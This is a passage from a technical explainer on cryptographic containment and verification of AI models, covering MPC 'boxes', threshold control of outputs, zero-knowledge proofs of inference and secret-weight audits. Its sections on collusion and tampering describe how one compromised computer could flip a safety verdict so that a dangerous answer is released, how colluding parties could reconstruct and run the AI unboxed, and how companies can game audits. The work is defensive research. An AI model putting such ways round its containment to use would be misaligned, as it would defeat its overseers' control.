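The computers can send out all the products in one layer of multiplications at once, so the delay depends on the number of layers. Ma and colleagues estimated that a run of BERT-base that took 1.15 seconds on their own hardware would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds between more distant sites with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of communication, or a little over 90 for each of the model's 12 layers.

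At that rate, the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 3,000 rounds per token. Communication delay would add only about 0.03 seconds per token if the computers were a kilometre apart, but ten minutes if they were on opposite sides of the Earth. At the longer distance, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take more than two months, nearly all of it spent waiting. The operators can therefore separate the machines enough to limit physical leakage without adding much delay, but they cannot easily put them on different continents.

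Terrisse suggests using more computers to do several layers of multiplications before returning to a line. Five computers holding points on a line could do two layers in a row, because the resulting curve has degree 4. But any two of the five could still recover the secrets, so the operators would be using the extra computers for speed instead of safety.

### Collusion and tampering

Whoever controls any two of Terrisse's three computers can reconstruct the AI by copying files, and nothing on the third would reveal it. This can happen without collusion, because an intruder who finds one flaw in software that all three computers use can take the shares from each of them. The operators could reduce both risks by using different hardware, software and staff at each site.

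Adding computers lets the system withstand larger groups of colluders but slows it down. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks that took less than a second to run with two parties took several seconds with five, even without network delay.

Shares have one advantage over ciphertexts. A thief can keep a stolen ciphertext until a better attack appears, but no future attack can recover the AI from the shares on just one of the three computers. Once the other two computers delete their shares, nobody can recover the AI.

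A computer that breaks the protocol can also change the result. In the example, computer 1 should announce 47. If it announces 48, everyone works out 33 instead of 30, and the computers end up with consistent shares of 23 instead of 20, so nothing looks wrong. If the product were the box's verdict, with 0 for fail and 1 for pass, the computer could announce a number 34 too high. This would raise the result by 3 × 34 = 102, which equals 1 when counting restarts after 100, so a fail would become a pass. One compromised computer could therefore get a dangerous answer released without learning anything about it.

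A box therefore needs a protocol that withstands malicious parties, which PUMA and FuseFSS do not provide. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presented the first efficient three-party system for large transformers that withstands malicious parties. In tests on full-scale models such as BERT and GPT-2, its speed during a run matched or beat that of several systems that assume honest-but-curious parties. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of protection to larger groups. In earlier protocols of this type, communication for nonlinear functions grew with the square of the number of parties, so going from three to seven would multiply it by more than five. In SMASH it grows in proportion to the number of parties, so the same increase would multiply it by about 2.3.

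### Sharing control of the output

The operators could give the computers to different institutions so that no single institution controls the AI. With seven computers and curves of degree 3, any four institutions can reconstruct a secret but any three learn nothing about it, an arrangement cryptographers call a 4-of-7 threshold.

The same arrangement helps with a problem in Christiano's design, where nothing stops the key holder from decrypting a rejected answer out of curiosity. The seven computers can multiply the answer by the verdict while both are still split into shares. A rejected answer then becomes 0, and an approved one stays as it is. If the institutions reveal only this product, nobody sees a rejected answer unless four institutions conspire. This gives much of the protection that Christiano wanted from a limited key, but it relies on a majority of the institutions being honest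 instead of on mathematics.

The number of computers limits how high the institutions can set the threshold. A threshold of five would require curves of degree 4, and multiplying on those takes nine computers. With seven computers and perfect secrecy, four institutions are therefore always enough to reconstruct the AI. Homomorphic encryption allows a higher threshold, because its secret key can be split so that decryption requires six of seven custodians, or all seven. However, the box's security would then depend again on lattice problems being hard.

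A high threshold also makes it easier to lose access by accident. At the extreme, everyone on Earth could hold a piece of the key, and every piece could be required. Anyone who disliked the AI's behaviour could then block its outputs by deleting their piece, but anyone who accidentally lost theirs would also block the outputs.

MPC gives institutions a more direct way to stop the AI than destroying a homomorphic key, which does not stop the run itself. With seven computers and curves of degree 3, every multiplication needs all seven, so any institution can halt the run by disconnecting its machine. This is useful for containing an AI, but *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* lists it as a weakness of existing systems, because a party can stop the computation by refusing to send data. The data stay private even then.

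Any four of the seven institutions could release an answer, but they could also reconstruct the AI's weights, run it without a box and keep the results to themselves. The other three might never find out. Dividing control therefore gives any coalition that meets the threshold the power that a single key holder would have had. Institutions with opposing interests are less likely to form such a coalition, but also less likely to agree on releasing a useful answer. If four of the seven are in the same country, its government may be able to order them to cooperate.

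Terrisse also worries that the same tools could hide an AI from the authorities. A developer could train a forbidden system on rented computers whose owners could not tell what they were running. Terrisse raised this concern about the quantum scheme and offered to stop the research if most people thought it did more harm than good. Existing homomorphic encryption is too slow to be much use for this. MPC is faster, but the developer would have to rent from several companies, and a court that ordered enough of them to hand over their shares could reconstruct everything.

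## DeepProve: proving that a named model produced an answer

Unlike both containment proposals, which guard against an untrusted program, proofs of inference guard against a company that might answer the hospital with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The company can rule this out by attaching to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from the weights it has committed to.

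Gailly and colleagues present DeepProve as the first efficient system for proving that a named model produced every token of an answer. It proves answers from small models on ordinary processors. Two systems from November 2026 apply related mathematics to much larger models. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves answers from a model with 32 billion weights, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion.

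### Turning the model into whole numbers

The company first commits to its weights. Proof systems need a commitment that lets the company later prove the value of a chosen sum over the weights without handing them over. An ordinary hash of the weight file would also bind the company to its weights, but a verifier could use it only by reading the whole file.

The company also has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only the leading digits, so a result can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits kept, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU may change the order of additions when it serves more users at once. Solberg points out that if this changes one token, every later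 token changes too.

Sable stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, and each group of weights shares a scale. At a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for 0.297. Every rounding step follows a fixed rule.

The converted model behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. Sable's versions of two newer models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

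### Sum-check on four numbers

Most of the proof concerns matrix products, which consist of many sums of products. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs (1, 2, 3, 5) by the weights (1, 2, 2, 4), and counting restarts from zero after 100. The company claims that 1·1 + 2·2 + 3·2 + 5·4 = 31. The two sides proceed as follows:

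1. The company cuts each list in half and pairs the first half with the second. The inputs give the pairs 1 and 3, and 2 and 5. It draws a straight line through each pair, with the first number at position 0 and the second at position 1. The input lines are 1 + 2x and 2 + 3x, and the weight lines are 1 + x and 2 + 2x.
2. It multiplies matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier the curve (1 + 2x)(1 + x) + (2 + 3x)(2 + 2x) = 5 + 13x + 8x². The curve's height is 5 at position 0 and 26 at position 1. These are the sums for the two halves of the lists, and the verifier checks that they add up to 31.
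3. The verifier picks a random position, say 2, where the curve's height is 63. The lines' heights at position 2 form two shorter lists, (5, 8) and (3, 6). The company now has to show that 5·3 + 8·6 = 63.
4. They repeat the procedure. The lines are 5 + 3x and 3 + 3x, and their product is 15 + 24x + 9x², whose heights at 0 and 1 add up to 63. The verifier picks position 3, where the height is 168, or 67 after the restart. The lists have shrunk to the single numbers 14 and 12, and 14 · 12 is also 168, or 67.

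Each round halves the lists, so lists of 4,096 numbers need only 12 rounds.

The verifier still has to check that 14 and 12 are correct. The 12 is a blend of all four weights, 2·1 − 3·2 − 4·2 + 6·4, whose coefficients depend only on the random positions. The company uses its commitment to prove that this blend is correct. The 14 is the same blend of the layer's inputs, which are the outputs of an earlier step, so it becomes the claim for the next sum-check. This process repeats backwards through the model until it reaches the question, which the verifier knows.

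A layer multiplies whole tables, so the verifier reduces the work to one sum by picking a random blend of the first table's rows and another of the second table's columns. If any entry in the claimed product is wrong, the blended result will almost certainly be wrong too. Multiplying the numbers for 1,000 tokens by a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights takes about 17 billion multiplications. The work of proving the product grows only with the size of the two tables, which together hold about 21 million numbers.

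### Why a false sum fails

Suppose the company claims that the sum is 32. The true curve's heights add up to 31, so the company has to send a different curve, such as 5 + 14x + 8x². Two different curves of this kind meet at no more than two positions, and the verifier picks one of 101. The false curve therefore has at most a 2 in 101 chance of having the right height at the chosen position.

At position 2 the false curve's height is 65, but the shorter lists give 63, so the company must now defend another false sum. It could send 15 + 26x + 9x², whose heights at 0 and 1 add up to 65. At position 3 this curve's height is 174, which is 73 modulo 101, but the verifier can see that 14 · 12 gives 67. Over the two rounds, the company has at most a 4/101 chance, or about 4%, of escaping detection.

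A false claim passes the check with probability at most nd/F, where n is the number of rounds, d is the highest power in the curves, and F is the number of values the verifier can pick. Sable picks from about 2^124 values. For a list of 4,096 numbers, n is 12 and d is 2, so the probability is at most about one in 10^36.

A company usually makes the proof without a verifier to send it random numbers. Instead, it computes each number by hashing everything it has put into the proof so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir method. It therefore has to fix a curve before it learns the position. Anyone can repeat the hashing and check the proof later. A dishonest company could try many curves until the hash gave a position where a false one passed the check, which is why the range has to be so large.

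Sable's commitment uses redundancy to prove the final blend of weights. The company treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and records its value at twice as many points as there are weights. Two different lists of weights give polynomials that differ at more than half of those points, so the verifier can detect a substitution by checking 153 random points.

Every inspection reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 Sable proofs could reconstruct all the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. Zero-knowledge systems add random numbers to hide what the inspections would reveal. FlashProve does this, but a single commitment covers at most 688,127 batches of requests.

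### Looking up the other functions

Exponentials and the smooth functions applied between layers are not sums of products, so the two sides agree on a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the company proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. For softmax, Sable looks up the exponentials, adds them, and looks up the reciprocal of the sum, which it uses for the division.

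The proof first turns each pair into a single number, by adding the input to the output times a random multiplier. Suppose the table then contains 3, 5 and 8, and the run used 5, 5 and 8. The company commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier picks a random Z and checks that

1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 8) = 0/(Z − 3) + 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 8).

With ordinary fractions and Z = 10, both sides equal 0.9. If the company had used a 6 in place of one of the 5s, the left side would be 0.95. The company cannot then adjust the counts, because it committed to them before it learned Z. It also could not have chosen suitable counts in advance, because no set of counts makes up for the stray 1/(Z − 6) at every value of Z. With further sum-checks, the verifier does not have to add up the fractions itself.

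The company also uses lookups to prove that it rounded numbers correctly. To show that 1,000 divided by 64 rounds down to 15, the company supplies the remainder, 40. The verifier checks that 15 · 64 + 40 = 1,000, and a lookup confirms that the remainder lies between 0 and 63.

Restarting the count gives a cheat two ways to pass off false results. First, if counting restarts after 100, then 108 is equivalent to 7, so the false statement 12 · 9 = 7 passes. The proof must therefore show that every number stays small enough not to wrap round. Second, 101 copies of a false table entry would add up to 101/(Z − 6), which equals zero, so the check would miss them. Sable restarts its count only after about 2.1 billion, but a run of 16,384 tokens needs some 700 billion lookups, so Sable divides them into batches too small for false entries to cancel out this way.

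### DeepProve's measured speed

A language model generates tokens one at a time, and proving each step separately would repeat a lot of work. DeepProve instead proves a single pass over the question and the finished answer. Each position in the text depends only on earlier ones, so this pass reproduces the scores used to choose every token of the answer. For a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 400, the proof covers one pass over 499 tokens, because the last token is never an input to the model.

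Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer family of models from Google. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines lets DeepProve reach 1,855 tokens a minute, nearly 11 times the single-machine rate for GPT-2, but doesn't reduce the total computation.

On the project's code page, Gailly and colleagues report lower speeds for sequences of 512 tokens. A server with 24 processor cores and 504 gigabytes of memory took 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 (67 tokens a minute) and 19 minutes for Gemma 3 (27 tokens a minute). The proofs were about 11 and 27 megabytes. Different text lengths or software versions may explain the lower speeds.

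The code page does not give the models' sizes. GPT-2's smallest version has 124 million weights, and Gemma 3 models have between 270 million and 27 billion. DeepProve handles Gemma 3 about half as fast as GPT-2, so the team probably used one of the smallest Gemma 3 models.

An ordinary pass of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 over 512 tokens takes about 2 × 124 million × 512 = 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations, or 0.13 seconds on a server that performs 10¹² operations a second. The 7.6-minute proof takes about 3,600 times as long, and a proof at the faster published rate would take about 1,400 times as long. Generating the text one token at a time is slower, because the server has to read all the weights for each token. At 2.5 milliseconds per token, the 512 tokens take 1.3 seconds, so the proof takes between 140 and 360 times as long as generating the text.

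DeepProve's developers have a commercial interest in it. Six of the ten authors work for Lagrange Labs, and a seventh, Christodoulos Pappas, was an intern there in 2025, according to Lagrange. The company promotes DeepProve to software developers and runs a network of computers that produce proofs. DeepProve's code is public under the company's own licence.

### Proofs for larger models

Sable's prover took 92.5 seconds on one GPU for a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B. Depending on the model and the length of the text, a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary pass over the same tokens. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

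Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The prover works only with those active weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover ran on one H100 with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. It took about 72 times as much GPU time as normal inference, or 94 times when the comparison system was at its busiest. A proof is 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

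Batching accounts for much of this speed. FlashProve handles 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. At the single-request rate, 1,000 tokens still take only about a minute. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

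These figures are well below the thousandfold overhead that *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) estimated for a small neural network. That estimate was too high even then. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which reviews published figures, points out that the timings behind it, 0.6 seconds for the proof and 0.008 seconds for the ordinary run, differ by a factor of only 75.

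A 72-fold overhead is still too high to prove every chatbot reply. But a company can make the proof after it has sent the answer, so customers could demand proofs for a random 1% of the replies they had already received. This would add about 72% to the company's GPU time, and a company that cheated often would soon be asked for a proof it could not produce.

### Whole answers, single tokens and separate parts

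Published speeds are hard to compare because the proofs cover different things. Solberg reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, handled models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM as a proof of components such as softmax. Wang, Lou and colleagues write in *zkAgent* (2026) that earlier systems generally proved the transformer's computation for a single inference but left out the steps around it, such as turning text into numbers and choosing the next token.

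*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a GPT-2 inference for one token in under 25 seconds. The code supports only GPT-2, and the recommended minimum memory is 200 gigabytes.

zkAgent covers the whole record of an AI agent, meaning a model that also calls outside tools such as a search engine. Besides the model's own text, its proof covers the tools' results, which the company could otherwise invent. Wang, Lou and colleagues measured 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2 with 512 tokens and call this 767 times faster than zkGPT. DeepProve's team claims an improvement of only 20 to 60 times over earlier work, although its 174 tokens a minute is slightly faster than zkAgent's 150. The gap between the two claims therefore comes mostly from how each team measured the older systems.

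NanoZK divides the model by layer. Wang reports in the abstract that, for GPT-2-scale models, a proof takes 43 seconds to produce, is 6.9 kilobytes long and takes 23 milliseconds to check. According to noze, those 43 seconds cover only one part of a layer, including set-up. Complete layers were measured only up to 128 numbers per token. GPT-2 uses 768, and the 68 seconds per layer given for that width is a projection. NanoZK can also save time by proving only the layers that matter most, but the company could then change the others undetected.

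ZK-DeepSeek, described in Yunxiao Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), is designed to prove complete inferences by a model with 671 billion weights. It cuts each matrix into small pieces, proves every piece, and merges the proofs two at a time until one remains. The final proof is the same size however large the model is. The paper's abstract and introduction give no time for proving a complete answer. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLLM*, also assemble their proofs from parts, with one reusable proof for each type of operation, and test both single operations and complete inferences.

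By default, FlashProve's proof covers one new token, the model's top choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, so its 111 tokens a second are mostly tokens that the model reads. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but the test is looser than requiring each one to be the top choice.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Reported speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion weights | Transformer computation of one inference | Under 15 minutes | Measured, without the surrounding steps |
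| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One token | Under 25 seconds | Measured |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 scale | One layer or part of one | 43 seconds | Parts measured, full-width layer projected |
| ZK-DeepSeek | 671 billion weights | One inference, by design | – | – |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Answer and tool results | 150 tokens a minute | Measured end to end |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole answer | 174 tokens a minute | Measured end to end |
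| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Whole answer | 44 tokens a second | Measured end to end |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One token by default | 111 tokens a second | Measured in batches of 24 |

*The speeds of the last four systems count every token in the text, including the question. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, Sable and FlashProve on GPUs.*

Companies have begun to sell such proofs, sometimes publishing less detail than researchers do. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical was solved. Its technical post reports a speed of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight Gemma model on one H100. But noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

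### When the model chooses at random

Chatbots often pick the next token at random, in proportion to its score. Such an answer would fail if the proof had to show that each token was the top choice, but requiring proof only that each token was possible would let the company pick any wording the model might have produced.

Sable solves this by fixing the random numbers in advance. The customer sends a fresh random value with the question. The company hashes this value with the commitment, the question and the settings, and uses the result to generate a number for each token in the answer. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 50, 30 and 20. Numbers from 0 to 49 select the first, 50 to 79 the second, and 80 to 99 the third. If the generated number is 62, only the second token is correct. The proof also covers this choice.

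The company could still refuse to answer until the customer sent a value that produced wording it liked. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals. Sable also proves that the answer ended at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, because otherwise the company could cut an answer short and prove only the part it kept. FlashProve does not check random choices, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete.

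### Spot checks on the model as it runs

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't run whole-number versions. A company that serves the ordinary floating-point model will sometimes produce a token that its whole-number version would not, and then it cannot prove an honest answer. At Sable's 86.3% agreement, only about 5% of 20-token answers would match throughout if the disagreements were independent. FlashProve's version disagrees with the original less often, at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. A company can avoid mismatches altogether only by serving the whole-number version.

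Song's system leaves the served model unchanged. The company records its computation, commits to the record, and proves only a random selection of steps and tokens, each to within the rounding error allowed for the hardware. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k random checks find a fault with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. Song assumes that a cheat could try 2^64 different records to find one whose random selection misses every fault. If half the work is wrong, each check halves the chance of missing every fault, so 105 checks leave the cheat a chance of at most 2^64/2^105 = 2^−41. The system makes three sets of 105 checks, 315 in all.

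Song acknowledges a large gap in the guarantee. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the resources. The method is also slow so far. In a setting with a weaker guarantee, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

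### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof from a system such as Sable or DeepProve shows that some set of weights both matches the published commitment and produces this output from this input under the agreed whole-number computation. The verifier relies on the underlying mathematics and the checking software, but does not have to trust the company, its staff or its hardware.

The lattice attacks of 2026 do not affect Sable or FlashProve, which rely on hash functions. zkLLM and ZK-DeepSeek use elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could forge their proofs. Software errors are a more immediate risk. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in the proof language Lean. A slow reference verifier, also written in Lean, accepts only statements the theorem covers, and the faster verifier agreed with it on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does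 not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly.

A proof does not show that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. For open models, anyone can check this by downloading the weights, applying the published conversion and recomputing the commitment. They also have to check the lookup tables and other constants, because a company that could choose these freely could alter the model without changing its weights. Solberg wants a public registry to list the correct values and warns customers never to take them from the server that sells the answers.

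If the weights are secret, somebody with access to them has to vouch for the commitment. An outside evaluator could test the model and record its commitment, or the company could prove test results about the committed weights, as in the ZkAudit system. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of auditors and users finding out whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version for which the results no longer hold. Even if nobody vouches for the commitment, it holds the company to one set of weights, so the company cannot quietly give one hospital a worse model than another if both check their proofs against the same value.

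Companies often put hidden instructions in front of a customer's question. A proof for the combined text does not match the question the hospital sent, so Sable's verifier has to see the whole text, including the hidden instructions. Song's design lets the company commit to its instructions while keeping them secret. The commitment shows that the instructions have not changed, but not whether they are harmless.

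A valid proof does not show that the answer is true or safe, or that no other model ran. Song describes the proof as a claim to possess a valid record of the computation, not a claim about which machine did what. A company could draft an answer with a small model, then run the committed model over the text. If every token is what the committed model would have chosen, the customer is no worse off, but the use of another model may matter a good deal to a regulator. Anthropic's team suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company's chips serve only approved models, but a data centre could supply a valid proof for every reply it sends from an approved model while running a forbidden one on its other chips. The regulator would also have to account for what every chip was doing the rest of the time.

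## ZkAudit: auditing a model whose weights stay secret

A proof of inference does not show how good the model is, what data went into it or whether it treats all patients alike. The company can publish test results, but outsiders cannot check them while the weights stay secret. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes ZkAudit, a protocol in which an auditor asks a question about the hidden model or its training data and the company returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof.

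Other ways to audit a model have drawbacks. If the company releases its data, weights and random numbers, anyone can repeat the training, but none of these stay secret. A third party could inspect everything, but both sides would have to trust it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) could protect the secrets, but training one eight-layer image model with a protocol that withstands cheating might take 5 petabytes of communication and cost about $450,000.

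### How ZkAudit works

The company first proves where its weights came from:

1. It publishes a commitment to every training example.
2. A public source of random numbers decides the order in which training will use the examples, so the company cannot choose an order that suits it.
3. The company trains the model in small batches. For each batch, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed examples.
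4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

The auditor then chooses a function F, and the company computes F(data, weights). The company returns the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. F can be any computable function, such as one that counts the training images that closely resemble a photographer's work. The auditor learns the result and the model's architecture, which ZkAudit does not hide.

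The company can refuse a function that reveals too much, such as one that returns the training data. But functions that look harmless individually can reveal private information when their results are combined. One might count the patients with a certain disease in the training data, and another might count them again without Mr Smith. The difference between the two counts reveals whether he has the disease.

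Proving training is harder than proving inference. In each training step, the computer works out how every weight should change to reduce the model's error, then adds a small fraction of that change. Suppose the system stores numbers in thousandths, the change is 70 thousandths and the fraction is 0.01. The weight should move by 0.7 thousandths, but rounding down would leave it unchanged. ZkAudit rounds to the nearest thousandth, which moves the weight by 1 thousandth, and proves that it rounded this way.

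### The audits and their costs

The largest image classifier tested was a version of MobileNet v2 with about 3.5 million weights. The other model, a film recommender, had about a million. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the rented server's price, the most precise setting cost about 12 cents per image for each pass through the data. The models lost little accuracy at that setting. For example, a classifier for 23 skin diseases reached 38.5% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training.

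| Audit | Question | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, within 5 percentage points | How highly does the model rank this item? | 600 samples from a film recommender | $0.42 |
| Censorship, within 1 percentage point | The same | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Do any training images resemble this work? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| Demographic disparity | How well does the data represent each group? | The same photographs | $108 |
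| Counterfactual | How would the recommendations change if the inputs or settings were different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

*Costs that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported in 2024.*

The censorship audit compares an item's score with the scores of randomly chosen items. An item that scores higher than 540 of 600 others ranks at about the 90th percentile. The sample sizes match a standard formula for 90% confidence, under which making the estimate five times as precise requires 25 times as many samples.

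These prices leave out much of the cost. The counterfactual audit trains the recommender twice, which suggests that one proof of training costs about $4,200. The censorship audit also needs such a proof if the auditor wants to know where the weights came from. The image classifiers started from a publicly available model, so a copyright audit of the flower photographs does not cover the images used to train that model.

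Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the counterfactual audit costs 0.07% as much as the average financial audit of a large American company. The audit looks cheap in this comparison because their recommender is so small. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody could afford to prove that training at anything like 12 cents per example.

Later work has extended the method to other kinds of model. *ZKTorch* (2025), from the same research group, can prove inference for every model in a standard industry test suite, including image and language models. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves the training of XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does the same for large language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, the company also mixes random numbers into its commitment to the weights. Without them, an auditor could guess a row of weights and check the guess by recomputing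 the commitment, because whole-number weights have so few possible values.

### Twitter's ranking algorithm

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published code for its "For You" feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the code does not directly specify how to rank posts. Models learn the ranking from users' past behaviour, and Twitter kept those models secret.

Daniel Kang, one of ZkAudit's designers, and three colleagues proposed a way to check the ranking anyway. Twitter would commit to its main ranking model. A user who suspected Twitter of hiding a post could ask for a proof of that post's score and of the scores of posts in the feed. If the hidden post scored higher than the posts in the feed, something other than the model had kept it out.

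Twitter had published the ranking model's architecture, so the group could build a demonstration without the real weights. Chen et al. (2024) later timed a version with 48.1 million weights. Each 6.8-kilobyte proof took six minutes to generate on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory and 22 milliseconds to check. Proving the scores of 50 posts would take about five hours, which is acceptable for an occasional complaint but not for every feed.

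The ranking model is one part of the system. Other software chooses which posts to rank and prepares the data about users and posts. Twitter could give the model false data, such as a record showing no likes for a post that people had liked, and still prove that it ran the model correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a full audit would also need proofs that Twitter read its databases correctly and prepared the data as described.

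X has since published much more. In August 2026 it released the production code, including a model called Phoenix and the real coefficients that set how much each signal counts (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). But users cannot tell from published code whether X runs it. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, thought in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that X probably used a specialised model instead of the Grok model it had published. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the running system with the code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Kang's method could make part of that comparison for any user at any time, without giving reviewers access to X's servers.

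### Benchmark scores and fairness

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a company to prove that its model produced each answer and publish the proofs together. Anyone can then check that all the answers came from the same committed weights and calculate the score.

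Their language model had only 250,000 weights, yet each token took 2,781 seconds to prove. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take 32 days. Today's systems are much faster. At the 111 tokens a second that Anthropic's team reported for FlashProve, one GPU could prove the answers of a 400-billion-weight model to 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each in about 75 minutes.

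Publishing every answer could let a competitor train a copy of the company's model. South and colleagues therefore describe a further proof that combines the results and reveals only the score. But an auditor who sees only the score cannot tell whether a face recognition system with good overall accuracy does much worse on women and on people with dark skin.

The company can prove fairness measures in the same way. One of the simplest is demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a favourable decision. If a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15. The bank proves that all 200 decisions and the subtraction were computed correctly, or just that the gap is below an agreed limit. A small gap does not show that the bank approved the right people, because a model that approved people at random would also have almost no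 gap.

### Keeping the test questions secret

A company that knows an audit's questions in advance can prepare its model for them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99% on the audit's questions and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, because the models did give those answers. They found that six of nine published systems for proving accuracy, fairness or privacy were at least partly vulnerable, often because the protocol did not require the company to commit to its model before seeing the test.

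The proposed remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws new questions at random, so the company can no longer adapt the model to the test. The company then proves its answers.

The auditor can also calculate how far the result applies to other questions from the same source. Suppose a model is allowed to get at most 5% of answers wrong. The auditor asks 10,000 random questions and passes the model if it gets no more than 7% wrong. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 9%, or of failing one that meets the 5% limit, is less than 1 in 1,000 in each case. In general, the probability of either mistake is at most 2e^(−2nd²), where n is the number of questions and d is the margin between the cutoff and the true error rate, here 0.02. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions to keep the same bound.

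With this method, the company sees the questions after it commits, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. Writing them may be too expensive. The auditor also needs to keep sensitive questions secret, such as those that test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

MPC can protect both the company's weights and the auditor's questions and correct answers if each party enters its data as secret shares. The computers then reveal only the score. At the speed of FuseFSS, the two-server system described earlier, 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens would take a model with 8 billion weights about five hours. But FuseFSS does not protect against a company that cheats. The company must also prove that its shares match its published commitment, or it could enter a better-behaved model. Even with that proof, the result might convince a regulator that took part, but a hospital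 that did not would have to trust the regulator.

Homomorphic encryption would also hide the questions from the company. At TurboFHE's speed, the same test would take one H100 about 26 hours and cost about $50 at $2 an hour. The company would still have to prove that it ran the committed model on the encrypted questions. If the proof took 72 times as long as the computation, as FlashProve's does for ordinary inference, it would take 11 weeks. A secure enclave could keep both the weights and the questions secret at close to normal speed, if both sides trust the hardware.

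### Matching the deployed model to the audited one

To stop the company from selling a different model, the auditor records the commitment to the audited weights, and customers check the proofs they receive against it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives an example in which a bank proves that its credit scores came from the approved model. The proof also includes a fingerprint of the approved input data, so the bank cannot change the inputs undetected.

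South and colleagues suggest that the company prove only the answers that a customer or auditor challenges. If 5% of answers come from a different model, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those answers. This works only if the challenges are random, because a company that could guess who was likely to challenge an answer could use the audited model for those customers and a cheaper one for everyone else.

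Any change to the weights changes the commitment, so each new version needs a new audit. This is a burden for companies that update their models every few weeks. An update can also change a chatbot's behaviour without touching the weights, for example through its hidden instructions or the filters on its answers, so the audit has to cover these and tie them to the commitment too.

### What a passed audit leaves open

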